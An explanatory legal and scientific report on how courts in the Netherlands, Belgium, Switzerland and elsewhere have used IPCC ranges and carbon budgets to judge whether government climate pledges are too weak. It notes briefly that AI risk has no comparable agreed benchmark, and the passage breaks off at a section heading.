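# Scientific consensus as a benchmark in rights-based lawsuits over climate and AI risk

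## What must a court know before it can call a government's pledge too weak?

In rights-based risk litigation, people claim that a state breaches their human or constitutional rights by failing to guard against a future danger. The best-known cases concern climate change. *Science in the courtroom* (Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues), a guide published by the London School of Economics (LSE) and Imperial College London in March 2026, puts the number of climate lawsuits of every kind at nearly 3,000, in over 60 countries. A smaller group challenges a government's climate policy as a whole, because its targets are too low or because it is missing them. *Separation of Powers* (Christina Eckes, Jasmina Nedevska and Joana Setzer), a chapter in the handbook edited by Wewerinke-Singh and Mead (2025), reports more than seventy of these cases by May 2022.

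Courts have ruled against governments in several of these cases, often with a number available to them. Sometimes the number came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as in *Urgenda*, where the Dutch Supreme Court in 2019 upheld an order to cut national emissions by at least 25 per cent. Sometimes it was a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a given level of warming. A scientific benchmark is a figure, range or threshold that the relevant scientists accept and that a court can compare with what a government does.

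Whether a court needs an agreed quantity, such as a carbon budget, to find a government's pledge too weak depends on how courts use numbers in the climate cases and on the legal duty those numbers help them apply. The answer matters a good deal for other dangers, including catastrophic AI risk, which is the possibility that AI, through misuse or loss of human control, causes mass death or comparable irreversible harm. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI, but AI researchers have no agreed quantity that resembles a carbon budget.

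### The duty to protect and the room for choice

A positive obligation is a state's duty to act to protect a right, whereas the more familiar human rights duties forbid acts such as killing, torture and censorship. Climate claimants in Europe usually rely on two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, Article 2 on the right to life and Article 8 on private and family life. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four of its members argued that heatwaves endangered them and that Switzerland was doing too little about the cause. Drawing on earlier case law, they argued that the test was whether the state had done everything the Court could require of it to protect their lives from avoidable risk. On their account, the duty to set up a protective legal framework arises as soon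 as there is a known and serious risk to life, while the narrower duty to take operational steps arises only when the danger is imminent.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8. According to the judgment's headnote, the Court read that article as including a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change on life, health, well-being and quality of life. This establishes that states have a duty, but not how much protection is enough. Governments have some latitude on that question, known as the margin of appreciation. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* describes the margin as the degree of deference the Court uses when it applies the Convention.

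The Swiss women conceded that their government could choose its own measures, but argued that it had no margin in setting the target, because global emissions had to stay within the remaining carbon budget to keep warming below 1.5°C. The Court gave states a reduced margin over aims and objectives and a wide one over the means of reaching them.

A judge has to know more as the margin narrows. If the margin is wide, it may be enough to ask whether a reasonable government could have adopted the policy, but if it is narrow, the judge needs at least a rough idea of where the minimum lies. Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented in part, feared that the Court and national courts were ill-equipped to assess whether states were complying with the majority's demands, according to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2024). The majority required substantial and progressive cuts with a view to net neutrality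 within, in principle, three decades. The majority judges had anticipated the complaint, and Eckes, in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, quotes their reply that democracy is more than the will of the majority and cannot disregard the rule of law. That reply answers the charge of overreach but does little to address the worry about competence.

### Judicially manageable standards

Judge Eicke's worry is part of an old argument about the separation of powers, under which parliaments make policy, governments carry it out and courts apply the law. A judge who calls a policy too weak, without a rule for how strong it must be, seems to be making policy. Judges therefore look for a judicially manageable standard, which is a test precise enough for them to apply by legal reasoning.

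The phrase comes from the United States. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), Tennessee voters argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that electoral districts with very unequal populations denied them the equal protection of the laws. The justices listed six signs that a dispute is a "political question" and so outside the courts' power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* quotes the list. One sign is "a lack of judicially discoverable and manageable standards". Another is that a judge could not decide the case without first making a policy choice that is plainly not for judges to make. A court that finds a political question loses jurisdiction, however strong the claimants' evidence is.

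The Tennessee voters passed this test and won the right to a trial before there was any figure for how unequal districts could be. Their case set out the modern rule on political questions, but the Court did not require state legislative districts to have roughly equal populations until two years later, in *Reynolds v. Sims*.

The US Supreme Court has rarely ordered dismissals on this ground. Leaving aside *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), Fallon, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, counts only two between the 1930s and *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). *Vieth* and *Rucho* both concerned partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party. In *Vieth*, Justice Antonin Scalia's plurality opinion found no manageable standard for deciding when the pursuit of partisan advantage goes "too far". A complaint that a climate pledge falls too short raises much the same question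 of degree, and is open to the same objection that courts have no manageable standard for answering it.

European courts have looser counterparts to this doctrine and tend to apply them later in a case. Eckes, Nedevska and Setzer find that separation of powers can come up at four stages: when a court decides whether it may hear the case, when it recognises a duty, when it finds a breach, and when it orders a remedy. In the Belgian *Klimaatzaak* litigation, it mattered at the last of these stages. The trial court found both a duty and a breach but declined to order specific emission cuts, since setting targets was a matter for the legislature and the administration. The Brussels Court of Appeal reversed that part and ordered a more ambitious target for 2030. It reasoned that a court stays within its role if it enforces only the minimum requirements of binding international norms or, where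 there are none, minimum requirements that it derives from "data on which there is scientific and political consensus".

This is probably the nearest thing in Europe to a manageable standard. It is less demanding than the American one because the judge need not know the right level of emission cuts, only a minimum that nobody serious would go below. Courts can also avoid the number altogether, for example by reviewing the procedure behind a decision. Norway's Supreme Court, in a case about Arctic oil licences that the claimants lost, held that judges need less restraint when they review procedure than when they review the political balance a decision strikes.

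A country's type of constitution does not seem to predict whether its courts will intervene. Eckes, Nedevska and Setzer place the Netherlands among the countries with a stricter division of functions and the United States among those where courts share more in power. Yet Dutch judges imposed a national emissions target, while an American appeals court told the young claimants in *Juliana v. United States* to take their case to the political branches.

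### Four questions and four kinds of evidence

To call a pledge too weak, a court has to take a view on up to four questions:

1. Is the danger real?
2. What level of protection is needed?
3. What is this state's share?
4. Is the state delivering it?

A hypothetical country emits 100 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Per person, this is twice the world average. Its government has pledged to cut emissions by 65 per cent, to 35 million tonnes, by 2035. A group of pensioners sues, saying that heatwaves threaten their lives.

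Whether the danger is real is a question of fact, even though the evidence has margins of error. It is a question for epidemiologists, who can count deaths in past heatwaves, and for climate scientists, who can estimate how warming changes the odds of the next one.

The level of protection is harder to establish. Scientists can estimate how many more people would die at 2°C of warming than at 1.5°C, but they cannot say how many deaths are acceptable. Somebody has to choose the limit, and a judge will want to find it in a treaty, a statute or a constitution. Modellers can then work out what the limit requires. They might find, for example, that world emissions must fall by 60 per cent by 2035.

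The country's share then depends on a principle of fairness, even when the climate science is the same. If every state cuts by the same percentage, the country may still emit 40 million tonnes in 2035, so its pledge is good enough. If every person in the world gets the same allowance, it may emit only 20 million tonnes (assuming constant populations), and its pledge exceeds that by 15 million tonnes.

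To judge whether a government will meet its pledge, a court needs emissions inventories and forecasts of what existing laws will achieve. If the government pledged a cut of more than 40 per cent and those laws would deliver only 40, it will miss its pledge. A judge can find this without deciding whether the pledge was fair.

Lawyers already sort their evidence roughly this way. Walker-Crawford and colleagues find that cases against governments use science to establish global goals, to test national targets against those goals, to check whether governments act on their targets, and to show the impacts on people. Avila, Campos and colleagues, who work for organisations that bring or support such cases, distinguish "ambition gap" cases, about targets that are too low, from "implementation gap" cases, about targets that a government is failing to meet. A benchmark that settles one of the four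 questions may not help with the next, and people can easily forget this when they say that "the science" decided a case.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Scientists nominated by governments and observer organisations read the studies on a subject and write up what those studies jointly support. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways of limiting it, and a synthesis report combines their findings. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. A full round takes seven to nine years, and the sixth ended in March 2023.

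The authors use a fixed vocabulary for probability, so that a word such as "likely" means the same thing in every chapter:

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
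| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree, without percentages. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) repeated findings from both scales in its 2025 climate opinion. For instance, human influence is "very likely the main driver" of sea level rise since 1971, which means a probability of at least 90 per cent. This vocabulary suits judges, who are used to asking whether something is more probable than not, but a probability about the climate system differs from the probability that one claimant's illness has a given cause.

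In the last step, government delegates approve each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus, while scientists in the room check that the wording stays true to the underlying chapters. The IPCC's findings therefore carry scientific weight, because they rest on a reviewed assessment of a whole literature, and political weight, because governments have accepted the wording. A state that disputes one of these sentences in court is disputing something its own delegates allowed. The procedure probably makes the summaries more cautious than some of their authors would like, but this may help in court because a cautious statement is hard to attack as alarmist.

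IPCC reports are much less useful for working out a single country's share. They contain pathways, which are modelled courses of global emissions. For a better than even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, global emissions would have to fall by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030. Walker-Crawford and colleagues note that such pathways are not prescriptive and give limited guidance on whether one nation's emissions fit the goal. The Swiss women made a related point against their government, which had relied on the global pathways. They argued that the IPCC itself had warned against reading the pathways as explicit assumptions about global equity.

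### What judges do with IPCC reports

For their guide, Walker-Crawford and colleagues studied 17 lawsuits between July 2024 and September 2025, reading the public pleadings and rulings to see what scientific evidence parties and judges used. Seven of the cases were against governments over climate policy, four sought to change how companies operate, and six demanded compensation from polluters. The researchers chose prominent and varied cases, so the sample cannot show how often courts behave in a given way. Two of the four researchers disclose ties to organisations involved in climate litigation.

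The most consistent pattern was reliance on the IPCC. Parties rarely challenged its reports and argued instead about what the findings meant for the legal question. The guide describes an informal hierarchy of evidence, with the IPCC at the top, followed by regional and national scientific advisory bodies, peer-reviewed papers, expert reports and, at the bottom, other public documents. An expert report may carry more weight if it simply explains what the IPCC's main findings mean for the facts of the case.

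The preference for settled consensus can disadvantage claimants who depend on the newest research. IPCC assessments are years apart, so that research may not yet be in any report, and judges may be reluctant to engage with it. What a court accepts as the best available science can then differ from what scientists regard as the best.

Judges in different countries also seem to trust the IPCC for different reasons. Drawing on work by Zhu and Fan, the guide reports that judges in Europe, particularly in the Netherlands, France and Germany, stress that the IPCC is intergovernmental and treat its reports as agreed by all parties. American courts care more about neutrality, and look to the rigour of the peer review and the expertise of the contributors. A scientific body in another field with expert review but no government approval might therefore satisfy an American judge more readily than a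 Dutch one.

### The International Court of Justice on the IPCC and 1.5°C

On 23 July 2025, the ICJ, the principal court of the United Nations, gave the fullest judicial statement on these matters in an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. All fifteen judges supported it. The opinion is not binding, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes, but it carries substantial legal and political weight.

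The ICJ judges had little to resolve about whether the danger was real. According to the United Nations text, they relied "primarily on the IPCC reports", which the participants in the proceedings agreed were the best available science. The participants included Russia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, so the agreement went well beyond the states that wanted a strong ruling. The Court called the reports authoritative restatements of the science "at the time of their publication", which seems to leave room for newer studies. IGSD's *Three Highest Courts, One Message* (2026) finds that all three international climate opinions it compares rest primarily on the IPCC.

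The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits its parties to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court held that 1.5°C has since become the primary goal. It relied mainly on decisions from 2021 and 2023, in which the parties resolved to pursue 1.5°C and encouraged one another to align their pledges with it. The Court treated those decisions as agreements on how to interpret the treaty. As further support, it noted that this reading was consistent with the treaty's demand that climate measures follow the best available science. Elsewhere the opinion quotes an IPCC finding that 1.5°C is not considered "safe" for most nations, so the limit does not mark the point at which danger begins. Scientists described the risks at each level of warming, but governments chose the limit, and their agreement gives it most of its legal force.

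The Court rejected the argument that governments may put whatever they like in their national pledges. A pledge must reflect a state's highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the 1.5°C goal, and all the pledges together must be capable of reaching it. What counts as adequate varies with a state's past emissions, level of development and circumstances, and the opinion gives national judges no formula or figure for a single country's share. The Court said that states must co-operate to achieve concrete targets "or a methodology for determining contributions of individual States", which suggests that the world does not have one yet. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that the Court did not examine the different possible routes to 1.5°C, with or without a temporary overshoot and with or without removing carbon dioxide from the air.

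A state does not have to guarantee that it will meet its pledge, but it must take measures reasonably capable of meeting it. The Court called the required standard of care stringent.

The opinion also implies that a state owes some duty of care before scientific consensus exists, and that consensus raises the level of care required. That level rises with the combined probability and severity of the harm, and the standard is more demanding when generally recognised evidence shows that serious harm is highly probable. But the judges added that states should not delay prevention because the science is uncertain. They agreed with an earlier ruling of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state falls short if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The Court was addressing environmental harm and states' duties under international law, so it is unclear how far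 a national judge would follow it in a rights claim about some other danger.

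## How did an IPCC range become a binding emissions target?

*Urgenda* required the Dutch state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from a table in the IPCC's 2007 report, which put the cut needed from developed countries at 25 to 40 per cent. The table was not meant as a rule for the Netherlands or any other single country. But over the next eight years, climate negotiators kept repeating the range, while Dutch ministers pursued a target within it and then dropped it. Three Dutch courts in turn held that the state could not go below the lower end.

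### A table in chapter 13

The range is in Box 13.7 of that report's volume on ways of limiting warming. Den Elzen and Höhne wrote the box, and a year later their paper *Reductions of greenhouse gas emissions in Annex I and non-Annex I countries* (2008) explained how they had arrived at the range. They took three levels at which the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere might settle, and collected studies of what developed and developing countries would have to do to reach each one. The levels are in parts per million (ppm) of CO2-equivalent, which converts every greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

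| Concentration | Developed countries, 2020 (below 1990) | Developed countries, 2050 (below 1990) | Developing countries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 25–40% | 80–95% | Substantially below baseline in Latin America, the Middle East and much of Asia |
| 550 ppm | 10–30% | 40–90% | Below baseline in Latin America, the Middle East and East Asia |
| 650 ppm | 0–25% | 30–80% | At baseline |

The developed countries are those in Annex I to the 1992 UN climate convention, and the baseline is what emissions would be without new climate policy. The Dutch courts used the 450 ppm row because that concentration gave a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 2°C.

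Few studies supported that row. The IPCC report cited sixteen for the whole table, and its authors also used four that were still unpublished. Their full list, including work published after the report, has only eleven studies that reach 450 ppm. Den Elzen or Höhne wrote or co-wrote at least five of the sixteen. The two left out outliers and gave more weight to recent studies that covered all greenhouse gases. But the later studies agreed with the range, and they saw no reason to revise it.

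Modellers typically started from a level of global emissions in 2020 that was compatible with the concentration target, then divided those emissions among countries by some rule. Under "contraction and convergence", every country's emissions per person move towards the same figure. Other rules are based on a country's past contribution to warming or its ability to pay. So every percentage in the box depends on an idea of fairness as well as on climate science. Den Elzen and Höhne reported the range that remained after they dropped the outliers, without judging how the studies shared out the effort.

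This mixture made the range unusually convenient for a court. Unlike the later global figure of 43 per cent, Box 13.7 had already split the effort between rich and poor countries, so a court could use it to settle the level of protection and much of the question of each state's share.

The IPCC claimed much less for the ranges in its table than courts later did. According to the notes under the table, the ranges did not imply political feasibility or reflect differences in cost. They applied to each group of countries as a whole. The studies for 450 ppm also let the concentration exceed that level temporarily by about 50 ppm. By 2008, den Elzen and Höhne thought that slow climate policy had made the necessary global emission levels for 2020 "almost unfeasible".

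### Eight years of resolutions

Governments took up the range within months. In August 2007, a working group of the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for developed countries, recognised that those countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent to reach the lowest greenhouse gas concentrations the IPCC had assessed. Den Elzen and Höhne explain that agreement was possible because the group recognised the range without deciding on it, and because the United States, which had not ratified the Protocol, took no part.

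At the UN climate conference in Bali that December, where the United States took part in the negotiations, the European Union tried and failed to get the same wording into the text. The conference called for "deep cuts in global emissions" and cited the IPCC report in a footnote. The citation included the page with Box 13.7, as Langemeijer and Wissink (2019) noted in their advisory opinion to the Dutch Supreme Court. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) counted Bali as the first in a line of endorsements. The footnote partly supports this, but the judgment omits that the negotiators had tried to agree on the percentages but could not.

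The wording then became firmer. In Cancún in 2010, the Kyoto parties stated that reaching the lowest concentrations "would require Annex I Parties as a group" to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent, and urged those countries to raise their ambitions, individually or jointly. In Durban a year later, they aimed for "at least 25–40 per cent". In Doha in 2012, they called on developed countries to achieve at least that much. The conferences in Warsaw, Lima and Paris referred back to these resolutions, but after 2015 the conferences no longer mentioned the range explicitly.

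The 25 to 40 percent range in Box 13.7 was a spread of results from different models and different rules of fairness. In the resolutions, negotiators added the words "at least", which made the range something to reach or exceed. This political change helped make the range usable as a legal minimum.

The governments did not commit to the cuts they said were necessary. The EU promised a 20 per cent cut by 2020 and offered 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts, but the others did not. The Netherlands had a national target of 30 per cent, and in 2009 its environment minister told parliament that a cut of 25 to 40 per cent was "necessary to stay on a credible track" for 2°C. After 2011 the government followed the EU's 20 per cent target instead, and the courts found that it never gave a scientific reason for the change.

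### How the judges turned the range into a duty

Urgenda, a foundation that campaigns for sustainability, asked for an emissions cut of 40 per cent, or at least 25 per cent. The District Court in The Hague ordered 25 per cent in 2015 under the duty of care in Dutch civil law. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018 but based it on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Supreme Court relied on the Court of Appeal's findings of fact, including those on climate science, and reviewed only whether that court had applied the law correctly and given adequate reasons.

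The Dutch government agreed that dangerous climate change was a genuine threat, that emissions had to fall urgently and that the Netherlands had to contribute. But it denied that the European Convention on Human Rights obliged it to do so, arguing that the danger was too global and unspecific to fall under Articles 2 and 8. The Supreme Court held that those articles cover any "real and immediate risk" of which a state is aware. It read the Strasbourg case law as treating a risk as "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if it takes decades to materialise.

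The state also argued that an extra Dutch reduction would have no measurable effect on world temperature. The justices replied that the Netherlands must do "its part". If a small share of emissions were a defence, most countries could use it, and each tonne a country avoids leaves more of the carbon budget for everyone. They based this partial responsibility on the climate convention and the international law principle that states must not harm one another.

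The Supreme Court of the Netherlands was more cautious than its reputation suggests in deciding how large the Dutch part had to be. It said that the question belongs in principle to politics, that judges must show restraint, and that they may find a specific duty only in clear-cut cases. One such case arises when states and international organisations agree so widely, on the basis of climate science, on how to divide emissions cuts that a court can identify a state's "minimum fair share". Courts may also require a government to show that its policy stays above the lower limit of that share.

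The Dutch Supreme Court looked for international agreement using what European human rights lawyers call the common ground method. The European Court of Human Rights set out this method in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey*, a case about trade union rights. When that court interprets the Convention, it considers other international instruments and the practice of European states. The state being sued need not have ratified those instruments, as long as they show "common ground in modern societies" on the precise point. The Supreme Court applied this method to the climate resolutions. They were not binding in themselves, but they expressed a very widely held view, so the Dutch courts had to take them into account when deciding what Articles 2 and 8 required.

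The target became binding mainly through this step, which is open to attack. Governments had deliberately kept the resolutions non-binding, for what the Supreme Court called "obvious political reasons", some of which concerned negotiating strategy. The court then gave the resolutions legal effect through the Convention, a treaty on another subject. Governments may therefore be slower to endorse the next IPCC figure. The judges' answer is that the duty comes from the Convention, which binds the Netherlands, and that the resolutions only help to show what the duty involves.

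That answer seems sound but incomplete, because the governments had agreed much more on what was needed than on what each of them would do. The practice of European states, which also counts under the common ground method, was mixed. The EU had committed to a 20 per cent emissions cut, but several EU bodies had called 30 per cent necessary, and by 2018 forecasters expected the EU to reach 26 or 27 per cent.

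Finally, the state argued that under the separation of powers, courts may not order parliament to legislate, and that balancing the interests at stake is a political task. The justices replied that the order fixed a result and left the government and parliament to choose the measures and the content of any new law. Langemeijer and Wissink had advised them to dismiss the state's appeal.

### From a group of countries to one country

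The state argued that Box 13.7 concerned developed countries as a group. Logically, the state was right. A group can cut its emissions by 25 per cent while one member cuts by 10 and another by 40. Den Elzen and Höhne also wrote only about groups.

The courts had several replies. The Supreme Court held that the range applied in principle to each developed country, because the climate convention and the Paris Agreement make each state individually responsible. States may agree that some will do more and others less, but the Dutch government did not claim to have made such an agreement about this range. It had also once read the range as a guide to its own target. It had given no reason why the Netherlands should do less than the average. The country's income per person was well above the average for developed countries, its emissions per person were high, and the EU's effort-sharing rules gave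 it one of the highest reduction percentages of any member state.

The last of these is the most convincing. The principle of individual responsibility gives each state a share, but not necessarily one equal to the group's percentage. The case for applying that percentage to a rich country with high emissions rests on evidence that most plausible rules of fairness would require at least an average effort from it. The same argument would be weaker for a poorer member of the group. When campaigners later asked for a percentage cut from the oil company Shell, the appeal court in The Hague could not find an agreed figure for a single company.

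### Did the IPCC say that 25 per cent was necessary?

According to the state, the IPCC reports did not imply that the Netherlands had to cut emissions by 25 per cent to meet the 2°C goal. Urgenda argued that the cut was necessary to keep the goal within reach and was also the cheapest way to do so.

The IPCC found that developed countries would have to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 if greenhouse gas concentrations were to end up at 450 ppm, but it did not recommend that level. The next row of its table gave a cut of 10 to 30 per cent for 550 ppm. Langemeijer and Wissink spent part of their opinion on whether the target was 25 to 40 per cent or 10 to 40, the range covered by both rows. The choice of row follows from the temperature limit, which governments had chosen. The Dutch state accepted the 2°C goal, the 450 ppm that went with it, and the cut of 80 to 95 per cent by 2050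 from the same row, and objected only to the figure for 2020.

Its lawyers also argued that the IPCC's next report, from 2013 and 2014, had superseded the range. That report described several pathways to 2°C and gave no percentages for 2020. The Court of Appeal thought it plausible that the IPCC had moved on to later years. It gave more weight to another point, that 87 per cent of the new scenarios for 450 ppm assumed that people would remove carbon dioxide from the air. The courts found that nobody had the technology to do this on a sufficient scale, and the Supreme Court added that basing policy on it would mean taking irresponsible risks. The Supreme Court relied on the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. It also noted that the 2014 and 2015 conferences still cited the older range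 after the newer report came out.

The judges came closest to doing science themselves when they preferred an older IPCC assessment to a newer one, partly because they found the newer one too optimistic. Almost everyone in 2018 would have agreed that large-scale carbon removal did not yet exist. But how far to count on its arrival depends on how much risk to accept, and the IPCC had not settled that. The judges settled it by applying the precautionary principle. The older studies were also somewhat optimistic, since they allowed for the overshoot of 50 ppm.

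The precautionary principle also affected how the courts treated uncertainty in general. The limits of 2°C and 450 ppm are estimates, so dangerous change might begin below them. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands treated this as a reason to cut emissions more and did not accept it as an excuse for the state to cut less. By then, scientists and governments had also moved towards a limit of 1.5°C, which requires deeper cuts. The Court of Appeal did not take this into account when it set the 25 per cent minimum, so that figure was already somewhat low when the order became final.

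### Why 25 and not 40

Any emissions cut from 25 to 40 per cent falls within the IPCC range, so a judge who picks one figure seems to be making a political choice. The District Court declined to order a cut of more than 25 per cent, because the state had discretion over anything beyond that. The higher courts kept that figure, which the Supreme Court called an "absolute minimum". The lower end leaves a government the most room, and it is probably the least political choice for a court that has decided to use the range.

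But the lower end depends on earlier choices. Modellers chose the rules of fairness, and the IPCC decided which results were outliers. In one study cited in the box, a 2003 report by WBGU, the German government's advisory council on global change, developed countries cut emissions by less than the range for roughly the same greenhouse gas concentration, especially where the report assumed low baseline emissions. So 25 per cent was the lower end of what the IPCC regarded as the main body of results.

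The state might have used this in its defence, but it argued mainly that it could cut less before 2020 and catch up afterwards. The courts accepted that different paths can lead to the same temperature. But they also had findings from the UN Environment Programme that later action would be harder, costlier and riskier, because emissions in the meantime use up the carbon budget. So they asked the state to explain how its later cuts would make up the difference. It replied that there "are certainly possibilities". The state had set its 2030 target, a cut of 49 per cent, by drawing a straight line to a 95 per cent cut in 2050. At the Court of Appeal's request, it extended the line back to 2020 and got 28 per cent.

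The Supreme Court of the Netherlands concluded that the state had to keep to 25 per cent because it had not properly substantiated that a lower target was responsible. This reasoning had support in *Jugheli v. Georgia*, a case about air pollution from an industrial plant, in which the European Court of Human Rights said that a state must justify such burdens on individuals "using detailed and rigorous data". The range therefore worked as a default that the government could in theory have replaced with a detailed plan of its own. A state with a credible, costed programme of faster cuts after 2020 would have had a much better case, though it is hard to say whether it would have won.

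Dutch policy was expected to fall only slightly short of the court's order. At the time of the appeal, forecasters expected the Netherlands to cut emissions by 23 per cent by 2020, with a margin of uncertainty from 19 to 27 per cent. This was much higher than the forecast before the District Court, largely because statisticians had changed their method and revised the 1990 emissions figure upwards. The Court of Appeal held that the margin of uncertainty was unacceptable given how serious the danger was. It needed a fixed target to reach that finding. Without one, it could have found the policy badly explained, but not that a 23 per cent cut was too small.

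Dutch courts have since gone further. In a case about Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, the appeal court in The Hague refused in November 2026 to suspend the state's duty to draft binding national targets (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*).

### The Belgian order of 55 per cent

A scientific figure without political endorsement may not become a binding target, as the Belgian *Klimaatzaak* case shows. In 2021, the trial court declined to set a figure, reasoning that neither European nor international law required the specific cuts the claimants wanted. According to the summary in University College Cork's *VZW Klimaatzaak v. Kingdom of Belgium & Others*, the court considered that the scientific report behind those cuts had merit but was not legally binding.

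On appeal the claimants, a non-profit organisation also called Klimaatzaak, asked for a cut of 61 per cent by 2030, with a penalty of €1 million for each month of delay, according to the law firm Freshfields. On 30 November 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal ordered the federal state, Flanders and the Brussels region to cut emissions by at least 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. Like the Dutch courts, it granted less than the claimants' main demand. Clifford Chance's *Brussels Court of Appeal orders Belgian State to reduce GHG emissions* (2023) describes the 55 per cent figure as the minimum the court considered necessary for effective climate action.

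According to The Brussels Times' *Federal, Flemish and Brussels Governments convicted for inadequate climate policy*, the Brussels judges based their finding of a breach on the same scientific and political consensus from which they were willing to derive a minimum. The breach covered both the cuts that the three governments had failed to make by 2020 and their plans for 2030. The 55 per cent is also the EU's collective target for 2030. To the extent that the figure rests on that target, it raises the *Urgenda* problem again, because the EU does not require the same cut from every member state. The court did distinguish between the Belgian authorities, clearing Wallonia, which it considered to be already playing its part.

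The ruling soon had an influence abroad. The European Court of Human Rights cited it in *KlimaSeniorinnen* the following April, according to the case note *Climate litigation, separation of powers and federalism à la belge*. It has had less effect in Belgium. The Flemish environment minister, Zuhal Demir, announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court, and complained that a French-speaking judge was imposing "collective impoverishment" on Flanders, according to Belga News Agency's *Flemish Environment minister to appeal against ruling in climate case*.

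The appeal judges had kept the case open to monitor compliance and put off a decision on penalty payments until they had official emissions figures for 2020 to 2024. The Climate Litigation Database's *VZW Klimaatzaak v. Kingdom of Belgium & Others* lists the case as pending. The claimants say the authorities are not carrying out the ruling. Klimaatzaak's *ALL RISE. Van arrest naar actie* describes the claimants' campaign to demand compliance, which they opened in the Brussels parliament on 21 September 2026.

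In October 2025 another Belgian court, the Brussels Court of First Instance, relied partly on the appeal ruling to hold the Brussels region liable for failing to regulate the climate effects of urban development (Schoukens, 2026, *National Report on Recent Developments in Environmental Law*). It did so without needing a percentage target for emissions cuts. The court found that the region's planning rules, from 2001 and 2006, were manifestly out of date and that the region lacked current data on how much carbon its green spaces absorb. It banned building on vacant plots larger than half a hectare until the region revises its land-use plan, or until the end of 2026 at the latest.

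## How have courts used carbon budgets?

The range in *Urgenda* covered only 2020. To test a government's plans for later decades, claimants have often turned to carbon budgets, which limit total emissions over time. The constitutional courts of Germany and South Korea, the European Court of Human Rights and the District Court in The Hague have all heard such arguments. None ordered a government to stay within a particular number of tonnes, but budgets have helped courts test whether a government can explain its own targets.

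### Why warming follows total emissions

Land and oceans absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit. Much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, so emissions add up. Each further tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already there absorbs most of the radiation at the relevant wavelengths. But land and oceans also absorb a smaller share of each further tonne emitted, so more of it stays in the air. These effects roughly cancel out, so long-term warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rise at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes.

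A limit on warming therefore implies a limit on total emissions. For 1.5°C, Forster and colleagues start from human-induced warming of 1.24°C, the average for 2016 to 2025. They expect another 0.10°C from causes other than carbon dioxide, such as methane and the loss of air pollution that reflects sunlight. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, or roughly 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of the decade. People had emitted 213 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025, and the researchers deduct another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost. After rounding, the remaining budget is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C.

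The size of the budget also depends on how sure one wants to be. The IPCC's 2021 report gave these figures for 1.5°C:

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget from the start of 2020 (billion tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|
| 17% | 900 |
| 33% | 650 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 67% | 400 |
| 83% | 300 |

A government that accepts a one-in-three chance of staying within a temperature limit has more than twice the carbon budget of one that wants a five-in-six chance. Scientists can calculate the budget for each probability, but they cannot say which probability a state should choose.

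The 2021 figures are now badly out of date. An often-quoted newer estimate is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025, again for a 50 per cent chance. It comes from the 2025 edition of the same annual study, which the University of Leeds announced in *Scientists find three years left of remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C*. The 2026 edition gives the same figure from the start of 2026, although people emitted roughly 42 billion tonnes during 2025, so revisions to the inputs must have offset most of that year's emissions. In November 2026, Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

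A judge who adopts a carbon budget relies on a figure that scientists revise every year. The budget fell from the IPCC's estimate of 500 billion tonnes to 130 billion in June 2026. Emissions account for about 250 billion tonnes of that 370 billion drop. The other third or so is due to revised science, mostly better models of air pollution and recent warming that was faster than expected. Forster and colleagues add that the budget could be larger or smaller by about 200 billion tonnes, more than the entire remaining budget, depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants.

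### From a global budget to a national one

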